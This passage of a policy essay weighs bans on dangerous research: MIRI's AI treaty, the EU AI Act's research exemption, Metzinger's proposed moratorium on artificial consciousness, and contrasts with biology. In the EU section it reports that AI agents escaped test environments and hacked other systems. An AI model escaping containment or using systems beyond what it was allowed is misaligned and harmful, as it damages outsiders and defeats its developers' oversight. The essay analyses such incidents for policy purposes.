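A ban on publishing algorithms would meet the same free-speech objection as the licence for Snuffle. American courts are especially hostile to rules that stop speech before it happens, and a treaty cannot override the Constitution. One of Scher's precedents for reviewing papers before publication is the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment someone thinks of it. But the courts have barely tested that rule. In 1979 a judge blocked *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, and the government dropped the case after other publications printed similar material. A ban that covered only running experiments would be easier to defend legally, but knowledge would continue to spread through papers.

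A ban could also require intrusive surveillance. Scher admits that governments could misuse some of his measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. In another part of their supplement, *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that states already ban dangerous technology, such as chemical weapons, without becoming totalitarian, and that their treaty would bind governments as well as companies. Training the most advanced AI currently takes a huge number of chips and a lot of electricity, so they think inspectors could leave ordinary people alone. If governments wait until a laptop can train such AI, enforcement would have to be much more invasive.

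That is a good argument for acting early if a ban will eventually be necessary. However, Barnett's finding that half the innovations he studied needed little computing complicates it. Controlling large training runs may be no more intrusive than controlling uranium, but controlling small experiments and conversations between researchers would be more intrusive.

Under MIRI's draft, companies could keep offering existing models, but people would also lose the benefits of future improvements, perhaps including medicines and scientific discoveries. Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligence "easily clears any reasonable bar" for a ban, because nobody benefits from a technology that kills everyone. Their conclusion follows if they are right about the danger. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely, or that further research is the best way to make AI safe, will weigh the losses differently.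 AI fits Gardiner's conditions less neatly than mirror life does, because many people care a great deal about what AI might give them.

The hardest objection to answer is that nobody has said exactly what the ban would forbid. Scher distinguishes banned research from controlled research, which could continue under supervision, but leaves it to others to decide where one ends and the other begins. A method for training a medical model with less data might work equally well for a general one. Scher accepts that it is hard to predict what a project will lead to, and that badly drawn restrictions could damage unrelated research. Proponents can reply that regulators could review doubtful projects in advance. That would reduce mistakes, but the reviewers would still need a standard, and the 2026 pathogen policy shows how much trouble a vague one can cause.

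### The European Union's research exemption

The EU has regulated AI more broadly than the United States, but its AI Act largely exempts research. Article 2(6) excludes models and systems developed and used solely for scientific research. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model or system before its developer puts it on the market or into service. Such work must still comply with other EU law, and the second exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The aim was to regulate products without interfering with scientific freedom, on the assumption that an AI system in a laboratory affects hardly anyone outside it.

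Anthropic and OpenAI put that assumption in doubt when they disclosed that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October 2026 the European Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) said some lawyers argued that the research exemption meant the law did not cover such tests. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

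The lawyers' reading of Article 2(8) is plausible. The article exempts testing done before a model reaches the market, which would cover a company's tests of an unreleased model. The exception for testing in real-world conditions may not help the Commission, because the Act defines such a test as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. A company that meant to keep an agent in a simulation did not intend to run that kind of test.

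The Commission could argue that an agent that reaches someone else's computer has real effects, whatever its developer intended, and that a narrow reading of the exception would reward the companies with the weakest containment. If the model was already on sale, the exemption for testing before sale would not apply. The Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. These duties run over a model's life cycle, which the Commission said in 2025 guidelines begins with the main training run, long before release. The companies could answer that the duties apply only to models they put on the market. No court has settled the matter.

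The European Commission can now fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A biology research laboratory needs containment for the organisms it works with, whether or not anyone sells them. It would be reasonable to treat AI experiments the same way when they could damage outsiders' property, and leave harmless research exempt.

### Research that might create a victim

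In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposed a global moratorium until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. His concern is that the systems researchers might create could suffer. Better containment would not protect them, because they would suffer inside the laboratory.

Metzinger thinks a system can suffer only if it meets four conditions. It must be conscious, have a model of itself as a subject, and be able to represent states as bad for it. It must also be unable to recognise its self-model as a model, so that it cannot distance itself from the bad state and experiences it as its own. If he is right, preventing any one of these conditions would prevent suffering.

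Nobody knows whether an AI system could meet these conditions, and there is no reliable test for it. Metzinger argues that this uncertainty is a reason to wait, given how bad the outcome could be. Software is also easy to copy. If there were a 1 in 10,000 chance that a system suffered, and a company ran 100 million copies, the expected number of suffering systems would be 10,000. Metzinger would let governments loosen or refine the ban as ethics and the science of consciousness advanced.

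Stich's definition of harm, as leaving someone worse off, has the strange result that creating this system does not harm it, because it would not otherwise have existed. Most people would still think it wrong to create a being whose whole existence was agony, so harm in Stich's sense cannot be the only thing that matters. Consent is also a problem, because nobody can ask the system before making it.

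A moratorium of this kind would affect few researchers if it banned only deliberate attempts to build a conscious machine. If it also banned knowingly risking one, it could cover much of the AI industry if large language models have even a small chance of being conscious, and almost none of it if they have no chance. Metzinger's proposal is easiest to defend for experiments that try to produce something like pain, because they carry the most direct risk of causing suffering and most useful AI does not need them.

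### What differs from biology

Much of the disputed work in biology takes place in universities and depends on public money, so a government can stop much of it by changing the terms of its grants. Such a change would have little effect on most advanced AI research, because companies pay for it themselves. But only a few companies have the strongest models, so officials have fewer people to persuade and can make a private request like the NSA's. Those companies can also restrict what everyone else does with their models. The enzyme supplier in 1974 could only ask its customers to respect the pause, whereas an AI developer can program its product to block a user's request.

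The unilateralist's curse still applies to research that can spread beyond those companies. A mathematician who finds a flaw in a code can publish it from anywhere, and once it is published, no one can contain it the way a laboratory might contain an infection.

Biological experiments need organisms, equipment and trained staff, and an accident may become apparent when someone falls ill. The largest AI training runs are easier to detect than most biology experiments because they need buildings full of chips and a great deal of electricity. Small experiments on algorithms are much harder to detect, and cryptography research may leave no trace except a proof. If a hostile government is the first to find a flaw in an encryption method, it has a strong reason to keep the flaw secret, so its victims may not learn of it for years.

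An official could check whether someone had made a mirror bacterium or a flu virus that spreads between ferrets. "Breaking widely used cryptography" is also fairly clear, though the mathematics that leads to it overlaps with harmless number theory. "Research that advances frontier AI" is much vaguer, since work on almost any application could produce a faster way to train a model. A government ban on training runs above a certain amount of computing would be more precise, but it would be a limit on chips, and MIRI's researchers think such a limit is not enough.
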